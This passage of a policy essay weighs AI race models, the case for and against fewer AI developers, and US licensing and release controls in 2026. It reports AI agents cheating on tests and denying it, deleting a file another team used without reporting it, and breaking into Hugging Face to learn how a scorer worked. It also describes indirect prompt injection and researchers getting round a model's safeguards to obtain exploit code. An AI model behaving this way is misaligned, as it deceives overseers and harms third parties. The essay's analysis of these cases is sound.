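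With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so the loss from the same cut is only 0.002. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 0.2, where the gain has also fallen to 0.002. The chance of disaster is therefore 80%, compared with 50% for two teams. In general, the equilibrium safety level is µ/(en), capped at 1, where n is the number of teams.

All five teams would be better off if they could trust each other to take every precaution. At the equilibrium, each team has a one in five chance of winning, and a win has a 20% chance of success, so the average payoff is 0.04. If they all took every precaution, the average would be 0.2, but any team could then raise its chance of winning by cutting back slightly on precautions.

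### When do more teams raise the risk?

The table gives the chance of disaster from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, with hostility at 1 throughout:

| What teams know | µ = 1, two teams | µ = 1, five teams | µ = 10, two teams | µ = 10, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everybody's | 67% | 83% | 9.7% | 21.9% |

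When risk-taking can make up for a lack of skill, adding teams raises the risk regardless of what they know about their own or each other's capabilities. When skill matters far more than risk-taking, the effect depends on what they know. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, take every precaution because cutting corners gains them so little. If they know every team's capability, adding teams still raises the risk.

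If each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can make the race safer. Only weak teams take big risks in that case, so a disaster usually requires a weak winner, and five teams are unlikely to all be weak. With hostility at 1, five teams become safer than two once µ exceeds about 7. Nobody seems to have measured µ for AI, so a government can't use the model to tell which column it is in.

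Hostility matters as much as the number of teams. With µ at 1 and no information, halving hostility cuts the risk from 80% to 60% for five teams, and from 50% to zero for two. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging into joint projects, though only merging reduces the number of developers. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study another option, a promise by developers to give away much of any extremely large profit from AI.

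The model also assumes that teams skip precautions only because they are racing, so a team with no rivals would be perfectly safe. Defenders of concentration ought to have to prove that assumption. Real companies also skip precautions to save money, or because they don't know which ones they need. Abbott had few competitors in infant formula, and its former employee's account of the Michigan plant, if correct, describes a company cutting corners without a race. The model therefore estimates how much risk rivalry adds, and leaves out whatever risk a monopolist would create anyway.

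### Does a clear leader help?

When every team's capability is known, the leader's safety level is its lead over the second team divided by hostility. With hostility at 1, a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3, and one that is 1 or more ahead takes every precaution.

The teams in third, fourth and fifth place make no difference to this choice. In the table, five teams are more dangerous than two only because the best two of five random teams tend to be closer together. Removing the three weakest teams would therefore leave the risk unchanged, while removing the second team would lower it. A costly licensing requirement seems more likely to remove the weakest teams than the leader's closest rival.

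Later models concern rival states, which, unlike companies, have no government above them that could enforce an agreement. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that a race is usually more dangerous when it is more "decisive", meaning that a small lead greatly raises the chance of winning. When states learn each other's capabilities, those that turn out to be far apart compete less, while those that turn out to be close drastically cut safety in order to win. On balance, the race is safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless the race is very decisive.

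That seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that knowing nothing is always safest and that more knowledge usually increases the danger. But in their model the developer with the highest score always wins, however small its lead, so the race is as decisive as possible. The two models differ mostly in how decisive they make the AI race. If several developers can sell similar products side by side, a small lead is worth little, and there is less to gain from having fewer developers.

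A weaker rival can still be dangerous. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) examine when a state that is behind would use a risky technology before learning how to make it safe. It may do so while still behind if it is capable and the rivalry is bitter. Otherwise, it waits unless it catches up.

People seem to behave this way in experiments too. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of participants played a repeated race in which an unsafe move immediately brought faster progress and more money, but added to a risk of losing out later. The maximum risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants who were ahead made fewer unsafe moves, and those who fell behind made more. Participants also became more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so. These patterns explained their choices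 better than their attitudes to risk did.

A wide gap between the leader and the follower makes the leader more careful and the follower less so. Whether the combination is safer depends on whether the follower can still win, or can cause a disaster without winning. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the follower can't cause a disaster without winning, because only the winner's AI gets built.

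The experiment is limited evidence about companies. In the version of the game that *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) describes, the risk falls only on the company that took it, while the fear about advanced AI is that a disaster would also harm everyone else. The paper extends the game to more than two companies, with AI models making the decisions. The models followed more extreme policies than people had, so they are poor stand-ins for human executives.

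A clear leader can also avoid a race by making a deal with its rival. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the state that is behind agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. (The International Atomic Energy Agency helps states with peaceful nuclear technology and checks that they don't use it for weapons.) When the rewards for being ahead are high, this deal can prevent a race only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. Presumably a close rival would rather try to win, while a leader that is far ahead has little reason to share its discoveries.

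Another alternative to reducing the number of developers is to catch the unsafe ones. *To regulate or not* (2019) models developers that share a market in proportion to their speed, where one that skips precautions may be found out and earn nothing. Suppose five developers share a market worth 100, and one goes 1.5 times as fast by cutting corners. It would earn about 27 instead of 20, so cutting corners becomes unprofitable if the chance of getting caught is above about 27%. With two developers, a 17% chance is enough. The example leaves out any prize for finishing first, which would make cutting corners more tempting. Policing is easier with fewer developers in this example, but it also works with five.

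### The case for having several developers

In the race models, an AI "success" is good for the team that built it, and the public is not a player. But a company or government that alone controlled the most powerful AI could use it to crush competitors, spy on opponents or dictate terms to its customers, and nobody else would have a system strong enough to resist. The models include hostility because the teams themselves fear what a winning rival would do. Reducing the number of developers may lower the chance of an accident but make it matter more who the remaining developers are.

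Supporters of having fewer AI developers can argue that spreading powerful AI widely also spreads the ability to misuse it, and that a few companies are easier to supervise. But a government that ran its hospitals and army on one company's AI would find it as hard to shut that company down as the FDA finds it to shut down the only factory making a vital drug.

Shared flaws are another reason to want several suppliers. If most businesses use one model, an attacker who finds a trick that fools it can use that trick against all of them. Developers seem to have different weaknesses. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, includes a test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something an AI agent reads, such as a web page. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports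 that Google's newest models were among the best at resisting these attacks but did worse than OpenAI's and Anthropic's in a test of cheating.

But developers also share flaws. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute caught all five of the advanced models it tested cheating on cybersecurity tasks. Most denied it when asked. Companies that train models in similar ways probably get similar faults, much as ByHeart and Nara shared a risk by getting their milk powder from the same dryer. If each of five models had a 10% chance of a serious hidden flaw, and the flaws were independent, all five would have one only 0.001% of the time. If half of each model's risk came from a method that all five companies use, it would happen at least 5% of the time. Having five developers would then protect customers much less.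 A single software supplier also has an advantage over a single factory, because it can send a correction to every customer at once.

With only one developer, outsiders would also find it harder to judge its safety. Suppose a model cheats in 8% of tests. That looks good if its rivals cheat in 30% and bad if they cheat in 1%, but without rivals, nobody could tell whether a lower rate was achievable. Rival companies also have an interest in publicizing each other's failures.

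Much of the useful scrutiny doesn't come from competitors, though. Besides the tests Constantin describes, Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that a British evaluation found agents running on the two companies' models had taken unauthorized actions online. A public body could run such tests on a monopolist, but it would have less to compare the results with and might find it harder to insist on access.

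Variety in safety research is harder to assess. If five companies each had an independent 10% chance of finding an important safety method in a given year, at least one would succeed 41% of the time. A single company with the same total budget could also try five approaches, but its managers might back only their favourite. However, five rivals may duplicate each other's work, and a method that one of them keeps secret protects only its own customers. Companies do publish some of their safety research, which rivals can then use. Faisal mentions Anthropic research from August 2026, which found that models that learned to cheat during training went on to more serious misbehaviour.

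### What the cheating scores can't show

Gray Swan's tracker, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Cheating can mean tampering with the scoring, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent with orders to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it. Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios, repeating each variant five times. These are some of the results:

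| Company | Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |

OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models with the lowest scores, and the four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. These results aren't enough to conclude that AI would be safer if only those two companies could build it. If the other companies left the market, the average score would fall because the worst scores would no longer be counted. But we can't predict from these scores how carefully OpenAI and Anthropic would train their models with fewer rivals to lose customers to.

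All 20 models also come from the same market at the same time, so the number of developers can't explain why their scores differ. Two models from one company can be further apart than the best models of two companies. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon, though both come from Google, an established company. The gap of nearly 55 percentage points probably reflects how Google trained each model. Some of the smaller differences may be chance, since the plausible range for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, but it also sells private tests to AI developers.

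The scores are evidence against the simplest version of the race argument, in which competition always reduces safety. OpenAI reached 0.8% while competing hard. Customers dislike agents that fake their work, so a company can profit by fixing the problem. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues that liability, coordination and the value of reliable systems can outweigh competitive pressure. But buyers have less reason to pay to prevent harm to people who aren't customers. The race models are about this kind of harm, which the cheating test mostly doesn't measure.

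### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, investigated the attack. They concluded in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the agents' main motive was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's own investigation found that its monitoring had failed to alert the staff running the test. Hugging Face disclosed the attack before OpenAI knew that its own agents were responsible.

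The incident fits the race argument, because we would expect a company in a hurry to monitor inadequately, but none of these findings shows that OpenAI neglected its monitoring because of its rivals. A sole developer could have run the same test and missed the same warnings, particularly if it had never seen agents behave that way. The incident also fits the argument for outside scrutiny, since another company noticed the attack and AI executives then pressed OpenAI for details, as Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) describes. But a bank or a hospital could also have reported a break-in, however many AI developers there were.

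A single incident at one company can't separate these explanations. A better test would look at what developers do when the competition changes. For example, researchers could measure whether companies spend less time testing their models before release when a close rival has just launched one, using similar products without such a rival as the comparison group. If testing got shorter only where a rival had launched, that would be direct evidence of a race. To show that fewer developers would help, researchers would also need to find that testing gets longer when a rival drops out, and that the extra testing catches dangerous faults.

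## Would AI licensing protect the leading developers?

Most people who want governments to license advanced AI models want someone other than the developer to check a model before its public release. Critics answer that licensing would reduce the number of developers even if supporters don't intend that, and some suspect that large companies have asked for licensing because it would have that effect.

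### From a Senate hearing to an "FDA for AI"

AI licensing got its first big audience at a US Senate hearing on 16 May 2023. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told senators that companies building the most powerful models should have to meet safety requirements, including internal and external testing before release. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) suggested enforcing this through "licensing or registration requirements" for models above some threshold of capability. Registration is much weaker than licensing, and when senators asked what he would do, Altman proposed an agency that could grant licences and take them away (*Some quotes from Tuesday's Senate hearing on AI*).

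Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, wanted independent scientists to examine new AI systems before wide release, in something like a clinical trial, because he didn't trust the companies. In written testimony reproduced in Digital Watch's *Oversight of AI* (2023), he said their preferred plan amounted to "trust us", and that OpenAI had endorsed independent audits but, to his knowledge, had not submitted to one. At the hearing he also asked for an agency that could recall systems after release.

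Altman could cite the more than six months OpenAI spent testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it, and a preliminary evaluation by an outside group. But OpenAI had arranged that evaluation, and no rule required it to act on the results. AIwire (2023) reported that some AI experts applauded Altman's proposal and others disdained it.

Two months later, Markus Anderljung and more than 20 co-authors published a fuller case in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Some of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They argued that models can develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of models already in use, and that models can spread quickly through theft or open release. They proposed safety standards, registration and some means of enforcement, with licences as one option.

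In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for research behind modern AI, called for an approval system like the FDA's (Shibu, 2026, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*). The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 reported in *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) that the idea had come up at a closed briefing for senators that he had just attended. Hinton wants developers to have to prove that a model is safe, instead of leaving the public to find out that it isn't, but he does not want AI development to stop.

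Another Chinese report, 凤凰网's *“AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制* (2026), gives Hinton's reasoning. He says that convincing the FDA to approve a drug takes about a billion dollars' worth of work, and he thinks AI companies should face at least that kind of requirement. He also thinks time is short because AI is already helping to improve AI, and he guessed that things could be much worse in a year or two. His figure is in line with published estimates for drugs, but those include the costs of discovery and of failed drugs.

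### The objections

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued in June 2023 that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. The cost of building a model with any given ability falls quickly, so a regulator would have to police more and more developers. They also expected licensing to concentrate the industry and make it less safe, because a flaw in one model would affect everyone who relied on it.

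The cost of building a model with a given level of ability has fallen, but the cost of building the most capable model has kept rising. A licence that applied only to the most capable models could therefore cover just a few developers for a while. It could delay the spread of a dangerous ability, but not prevent it. The value of that delay depends on how people use it, for example to fix the software that the model could attack.

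Neel Guha and colleagues, in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, objected that regulators' tools often don't match their goals. For example, a licence for the largest models would do nothing about a small program that screens job applicants unfairly. Goals can also conflict, since letting more outsiders inspect a model makes it harder to keep secure. And if lawmakers try to cover every harm with one licence, they may regulate ordinary software too. A broader licence would also be more likely to entrench the leading developers, because each additional goal adds tests that a small company has to pay for.

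Daniel Castro rejects the comparison with the FDA altogether in *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*. He published it in 2026 for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, after a White House adviser compared a possible executive order to FDA review. He argues that an AI model is an information product, closer to a publication than to a drug, and that American law punishes harmful speech afterwards instead of requiring permission in advance. His argument is stronger for chatbots than for agents that can act, such as the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's computers.

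Castro also points out that developers often work on a new model for only months, while the FAA takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft. But approval can be faster. The FDA usually decides on a moderate-risk device within 90 days.

He also worries that approval would turn technical decisions into political ones. A government could hold up a developer's next model because of a dispute, and he gives Anthropic's quarrel with the US Department of War as an example. If he is right, a licence would be risky protection for the leading companies, because it would also give officials power over them. Companies would compete partly on their standing with the regulator, which would favour those that can afford a large staff in Washington.

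### What the companies have asked for

If the leading developers saw licensing as protection from competitors, we might expect them to have kept lobbying for it, but they mostly haven't. Microsoft did propose licences in May 2023, both for highly capable models and for the large data centres that run them. Its own data centres could then have been among the few licensed to run powerful models.

OpenAI's record is less consistent. Time magazine reported in June 2023 that the company had lobbied the European Union to soften its AI law, arguing that general-purpose models shouldn't automatically count as high-risk. In 2024 OpenAI opposed a California bill that would have required safety plans for the largest models, though not a licence. In May 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked Altman about a European-style system of prior approval, and Altman said it would be "disastrous". Hinton, quoted by Fortune,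 complained that the big companies were lobbying for less regulation when there was already hardly any.

By 2026 the heads of the leading AI companies were divided over regulation. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a proposal by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for an industry body modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Satya Nadella of Microsoft praised it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta reportedly told President Trump that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea.

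An industry body could protect incumbents more easily than a government agency could, because its members would help write the tests that newcomers must pass. Ramzanali and Lenhart warn that FINRA works only because it enforces laws passed by Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. They prefer a new expert agency that also promotes competition.

In 2024, Kevin Wei and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence AI policy. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, or influencing which problems and solutions lawmakers discuss, and 13 mentioned direct advocacy. The experts worried mainly that industry influence would lead to weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that stress some goals at the expense of others. The interviews recorded experts' beliefs and did not measure what the companies achieved. Still, the experts' main fear was nearly the opposite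 of that of licensing's critics, who worry that licensing would protect the leading developers.

A company's lobbying is also a poor guide to whether a rule would protect it. Thomas found that the largest drug companies gained overall from the 1962 rules even though their own research became less productive. An AI company might likewise oppose an approval requirement because of the delay, but still gain an advantage over its smaller rivals if the requirement became law.

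### Who could afford approval?

Training a frontier model is already too expensive for almost everyone. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed plan for approving frontier models, reports that the most expensive training run up to 2017 cost about $600,000, and that the best models cost over $100 million by 2024. If the trend continued, training a single model would cost $1 billion by 2027. Developers also pay for research that never becomes a product. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research in 2024, mostly on experiments rather than the final training of released models.

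Nobody knows what approval would cost for an AI model. A possible stand-in is the $75 million that companies in the device survey by Makower and colleagues spent on FDA-linked stages for a high-risk device. That would add 7.5% to the cost of a $1 billion training run and 75% to the cost of a $100 million run. It would be more than seven times the budget of a start-up with $10 million, but that start-up couldn't have built a frontier model anyway. Approval would therefore exclude few companies from the frontier that computing costs don't already exclude.

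The companies more likely to suffer are those just behind the frontier, which sell slightly weaker models for much less. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, said that the final training run for its V3 model, released in December 2024, cost about $5.6 million, not counting earlier research. V3 came close to the leading American models on many tests. Epoch AI estimates that the run took about 3.4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, the usual measure of computing power in proposed thresholds. At the same price per operation, the burden of a $75 million approval would depend on the threshold like this:

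| Approval applies above | Cost of the smallest covered training run | Approval cost as a share of training cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ operations | $16 million | about 460% |
| 10²⁶ operations | $164 million | 46% |
| 10²⁷ operations | $1.6 billion | 4.6% |

If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, approval would cost the smallest covered developers several times as much as training, while at 10²⁷ it would add little to their costs. But a threshold high enough to spare small developers can also miss capable models. DeepSeek-V3, for example, was trained with about a thirtieth of the computing needed to reach a 10²⁶ threshold.

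A fixed threshold also gets stricter over time. If the price of computing fell by 30% a year, the $164 million run would cost about $28 million after five years, and a $75 million approval would go from costing less than half as much as the run to nearly three times as much. A regulator could raise the threshold to compensate, but training methods also improve, so the models below it would become more capable. *Certified Safe* lists the weakness of computing thresholds among its main unsolved problems.

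Approval might cost far less than $75 million, since AI tests need no patients and the leading companies already run many of them. OpenAI voluntarily spent six months testing GPT-4 before releasing it. A law requiring the same of every developer would change little for OpenAI, but it would delay a rival that had planned to skip the tests by six months. Making such rivals run the tests is the purpose of a safety rule, but it would also give OpenAI an advantage.

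Delay could matter more than the cost of the tests. A drug usually has years of patent protection after approval, but better AI models may overtake a new one within a year, so a three-month review could use up a quarter of its time among the best models. As with devices, the wait would be hardest on a new company with nothing else to sell.

### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Carpenter and Ezell doubt that the FDA's approval process would suit frontier AI if governments simply copied it. Approval requires the regulator to know what it is approving. A drug stays the same after approval, but a developer can keep updating an AI model, and other companies can retrain it or connect it to new tools. If every change needed approval, the costs would multiply. If only the original model needed it, small changes could add up unexamined, as they have in chains of 510(k) devices.

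Drug reviewers also know roughly what can go wrong. Many drugs damage the liver, for instance, and reviewers have established tests and statistics for that risk. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI may involve deep uncertainty, where nobody can list the possible harms or give them sensible probabilities. In Carpenter's model of a learning regulator, trial results gradually reduce the margin the regulator adds for uncertainty. More results wouldn't help if the tests measured the wrong danger. An AI agent may also behave differently in a test than in ordinary use, or try to trick the scorer, as OpenAI's agents did in the Hugging Face attack.

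Harm from AI can also spread to people who never used it. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, so a trial can compare the benefits and harms among its own patients. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the user may be perfectly satisfied with the product, and a test that looked only at users would count this as a success. (Vaccines and other biological products can also carry risks that spread, but specialists often know which warning signs to look for.)

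The FDA also gets help from doctors and insurers, who make it hard to sell an unapproved drug. Companies can't easily hide a drug trial either, because it needs hospitals and patients. But an AI developer could train a powerful model and use it only inside the company, without any customer knowing that it exists.

Frontier AI has a manageable number of firms, which is one of the conditions Carpenter and Ezell describe. *Certified Safe* counts it in favour of approval that the cost of training keeps the pool of models small. But a regulator that can do its job only while there are few developers has little reason to welcome new ones.

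*Certified Safe* models its plan on how the FAA certifies aircraft. A developer would need permission to train any model using more computing power than a set threshold. The application would describe the model, give a timetable, estimate how the model's abilities would develop and show that safety and security measures were in place. During training, the regulator would write requirements for release, and the developer would plan an experiment to show that the model met each one. After training, the developer would run the experiments and the regulator would check the results. If the model passed, the regulator would issue a card stating how the developer could deploy it and which safeguards had to stay in place.

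This addresses some weaknesses in the comparison with drugs. The rule would apply to a training run, which is easier to define than a product that keeps changing. It would also start early enough to cover theft and secret use inside the company, though *Certified Safe* acknowledges that enforcement would be difficult. The plan does less to address deep uncertainty. *Certified Safe* lists both a complete set of release requirements and reliable experiments to test them as problems researchers still have to solve, so the plan provides a procedure for making decisions but not yet the criteria.

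*Certified Safe* also makes the FAA's record look better than it should. It reports only two deaths in American commercial aviation since 2010. That figure excludes the 346 people who died in the two 737 MAX crashes because the flights were in Indonesia and Ethiopia, although the FAA had certified the aircraft. The plan would probably also favour experienced developers, as FDA review does.

### Models that anyone can download

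Open-weight models are the hardest case for licensing. When a developer runs a model on its own servers, it can watch for misuse, correct faults and withdraw the model. Altman said OpenAI offers its most capable models only through its own services partly so that it can monitor and stop misuse. After an open release, copies run on computers that the developer doesn't control, and users can retrain them to remove the safeguards. The copies would keep working even if a regulator revoked the developer's licence.

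Suppose users discover a serious flaw two months after a model's release. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the developer can withdraw it, and the harm lasts two months. If it is open-weight, people may keep using it for two years, until better models replace it, so the harm would last 12 times as long. A regulator that accepted a 6% chance of such a flaw in the hosted model would have to require a chance of no more than 0.5% in the open-weight model to keep the expected harm the same. If developers couldn't show that the risk was that low, a licensing rule would in practice ban open-weight models.

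Such a ban could protect the leading developers far more than the cost of testing would. Open-weight models compete somewhat like generic drugs, because any company with servers can offer the same model. Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) explains that this competition pushes prices towards the cost of computing. If licences were available only for models run on their developers' own servers, that pressure would disappear.

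Chinese companies now make the open-weight models that developers most often choose, and an American licensing law wouldn't bind those companies at home. Castro argues that American firms would bear the cost of approval while determined wrongdoers downloaded a foreign model. In that case, licensing would hurt the leading American developers. But if the United States also barred its businesses from using unlicensed foreign models, licensing would protect those developers from some of their cheapest rivals.

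Safety could be a reason for such a ban, since independent tests found that the Chinese models were much easier to trick into ignoring their safeguards. The ban would be hard to enforce, though, because anyone can copy a model over the internet, whereas the FDA can stop a shipment of foreign pills at the border.

The Manhattan Institute proposes a trade instead. The leading American labs are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. In return, the institute would have them regularly release capable open-weight models, once each had passed an independent risk evaluation. The review would then lead to more competition, though the protected companies would also have more opportunities to cooperate in ways that hurt their customers. The evaluators would need to be very confident in their tests, because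 nobody could withdraw a released model that later turned out to be dangerous.

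## What have controls on AI releases done so far?

The United States has no licensing law for AI models, but in the summer of 2026 its government held back the newest models of two leading companies. China has required many AI services to register before public launch since 2023. The European Union has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models but does not require them to get permission before release. These measures are recent, and nobody has measured their effects the way Rogers measured the effects of device rules.

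### The June order and the June shutdown

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026) reports that on 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which models would be released once they were "proven safe, just like an FDA drug". Five days later, The Star's *No new bureaucracy to police AI products in the US, Hassett says* (2026) reports, he said that nobody there wanted "a giant new bureaucracy to approve AIs". Tech Policy Press describes a dispute between officials who saw Mythos as a national security emergency and a group around David Sacks that saw it as a competitive asset. Sacks's group got a draft that ruled out mandatory licensing, but he reportedly still worried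 that voluntary reviews would eventually become mandatory.

President Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The head of the National Security Agency uses secret tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners with the government. The order states that nothing in the section on these models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models.

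The disclaimer only prevents officials from using this part of the order to create a licence. They kept their powers under other laws, and used one of them ten days later.

Anthropic released two versions of a new model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of vetted partners. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department sent the company a letter ordering it to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality as they logged in, so it shut both models off for everybody. A US official confirmed to reporters that the department had sent the letter (Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026)), but the government didn't publish it.

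The reason, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), was a report by Amazon researchers who had got around Fable's safeguards. They got the model to point out several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic then gave the same task to other models, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model. If that is right, the order removed very little hacking ability from the world. But Anthropic had an interest in that result, and the government has published no evidence of its own.

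Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses harmless programming requests more often. The government let some American organisations regain access to Mythos on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after it was taken offline. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change.

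### GPT-5.6 waits for Washington

OpenAI had GPT-5.6 ready at the same time, and two White House offices asked it to limit the model to partners the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. About 20 companies got the model on 26 June. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), OpenAI said it was complying because this looked like the quickest way to a broad release, and that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default".

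The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation ran further tests, and OpenAI kept technical staff in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the government had agreed to the release. The public got GPT-5.6 on 9 July, 13 days after the first customers. Altman described the talks as a "collaborative back and forth", according to Fortune (2026).

In Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026), a White House official rejected the phrase "green light", saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

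### A framework nobody may photograph

The order gave officials until the start of August to design the voluntary review. They finished on time but declined to publish the design. Companies saw the document at a White House meeting on 4 August but couldn't scan or photograph it, so some have been working from memory (Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026)).

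The known details of the framework come from people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports that it covers closed models, whose developers don't release the trained parameters, if they have state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks. The framework doesn't clearly define those abilities or risks. Several parts of the government share the review, during which the model stays in a high-security environment that logs every user, and employees' access is limited. The framework excludes open models and, apparently, many companies with less advanced systems.

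The accounts also suggest a gap in checks before release, which cannot prevent harm that a model causes before anyone proposes to release it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, for example, were under evaluation inside the company. Axios found no process in the framework for companies to report such incidents publicly.

In September, six companies signed an accord with the White House that contained four safety commitments but no dates. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, is a vice chair. The task force began work in mid-October by telling the labs to report incidents (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

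On 3 December it agreed dates with the six signatories, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. By 31 December each company is to have hired an outside auditor, formed an internal team to monitor model safety, and announced a timetable for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, when the companies also aim to have held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*).

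### Is it licensing?

Critics who agree on little else say that the controls are, in effect, a licensing system. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues this from the left. It says that no single step amounts to a licence, but that a company can't treat a "request" as optional when a rival has just lost its best product. It also warns that secret rules could allow favouritism. An administration could name one political party a trusted partner and not the other, or delay one company's model while approving a competitor's.

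The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, dislikes FDA-style approval but thinks the current arrangement is "somehow worse". The FDA has to decide on technical grounds and within powers set by Congress, whereas Anthropic got its models back through private talks, with no published standard to meet. In Nolan (2026), *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Adam Thierer of R Street, another free-market think tank, described a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime".

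The administration's answer hasn't changed. Besides the official's statement in July, its departing AI adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "There will not be an FDA for AI" (PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*).

Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as required tests plus a decision that depends on them. The GPT-5.6 launch comes close to that, because the government ran tests and OpenAI waited until after them to release the model more widely. But there is no proof that OpenAI had to wait. It could have refused, and nobody knows what would have happened if it had.

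The Fable shutdown was different because it recalled a product already on sale. Cato interprets it as a warning that companies will suffer if they avoid the voluntary tests. But according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had worked with the US government, among others, to test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before launch. If so, taking part in the tests did not protect it from the shutdown. A drug company that passes FDA review can at least expect the agency to explain a later withdrawal.

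In the same statement, Anthropic supports letting the government block unsafe releases through a "transparent, fair, clear" process set out in law, but complains that this wasn't such a process.

### Who paid, and who gained?

The controls first held back leading companies, contrary to what the entrenchment argument predicts. If a model stays its maker's best product for six months, a loss of 19 days is about a tenth of that time. OpenAI lost 13 days of general sales but kept its roughly 20 early customers.

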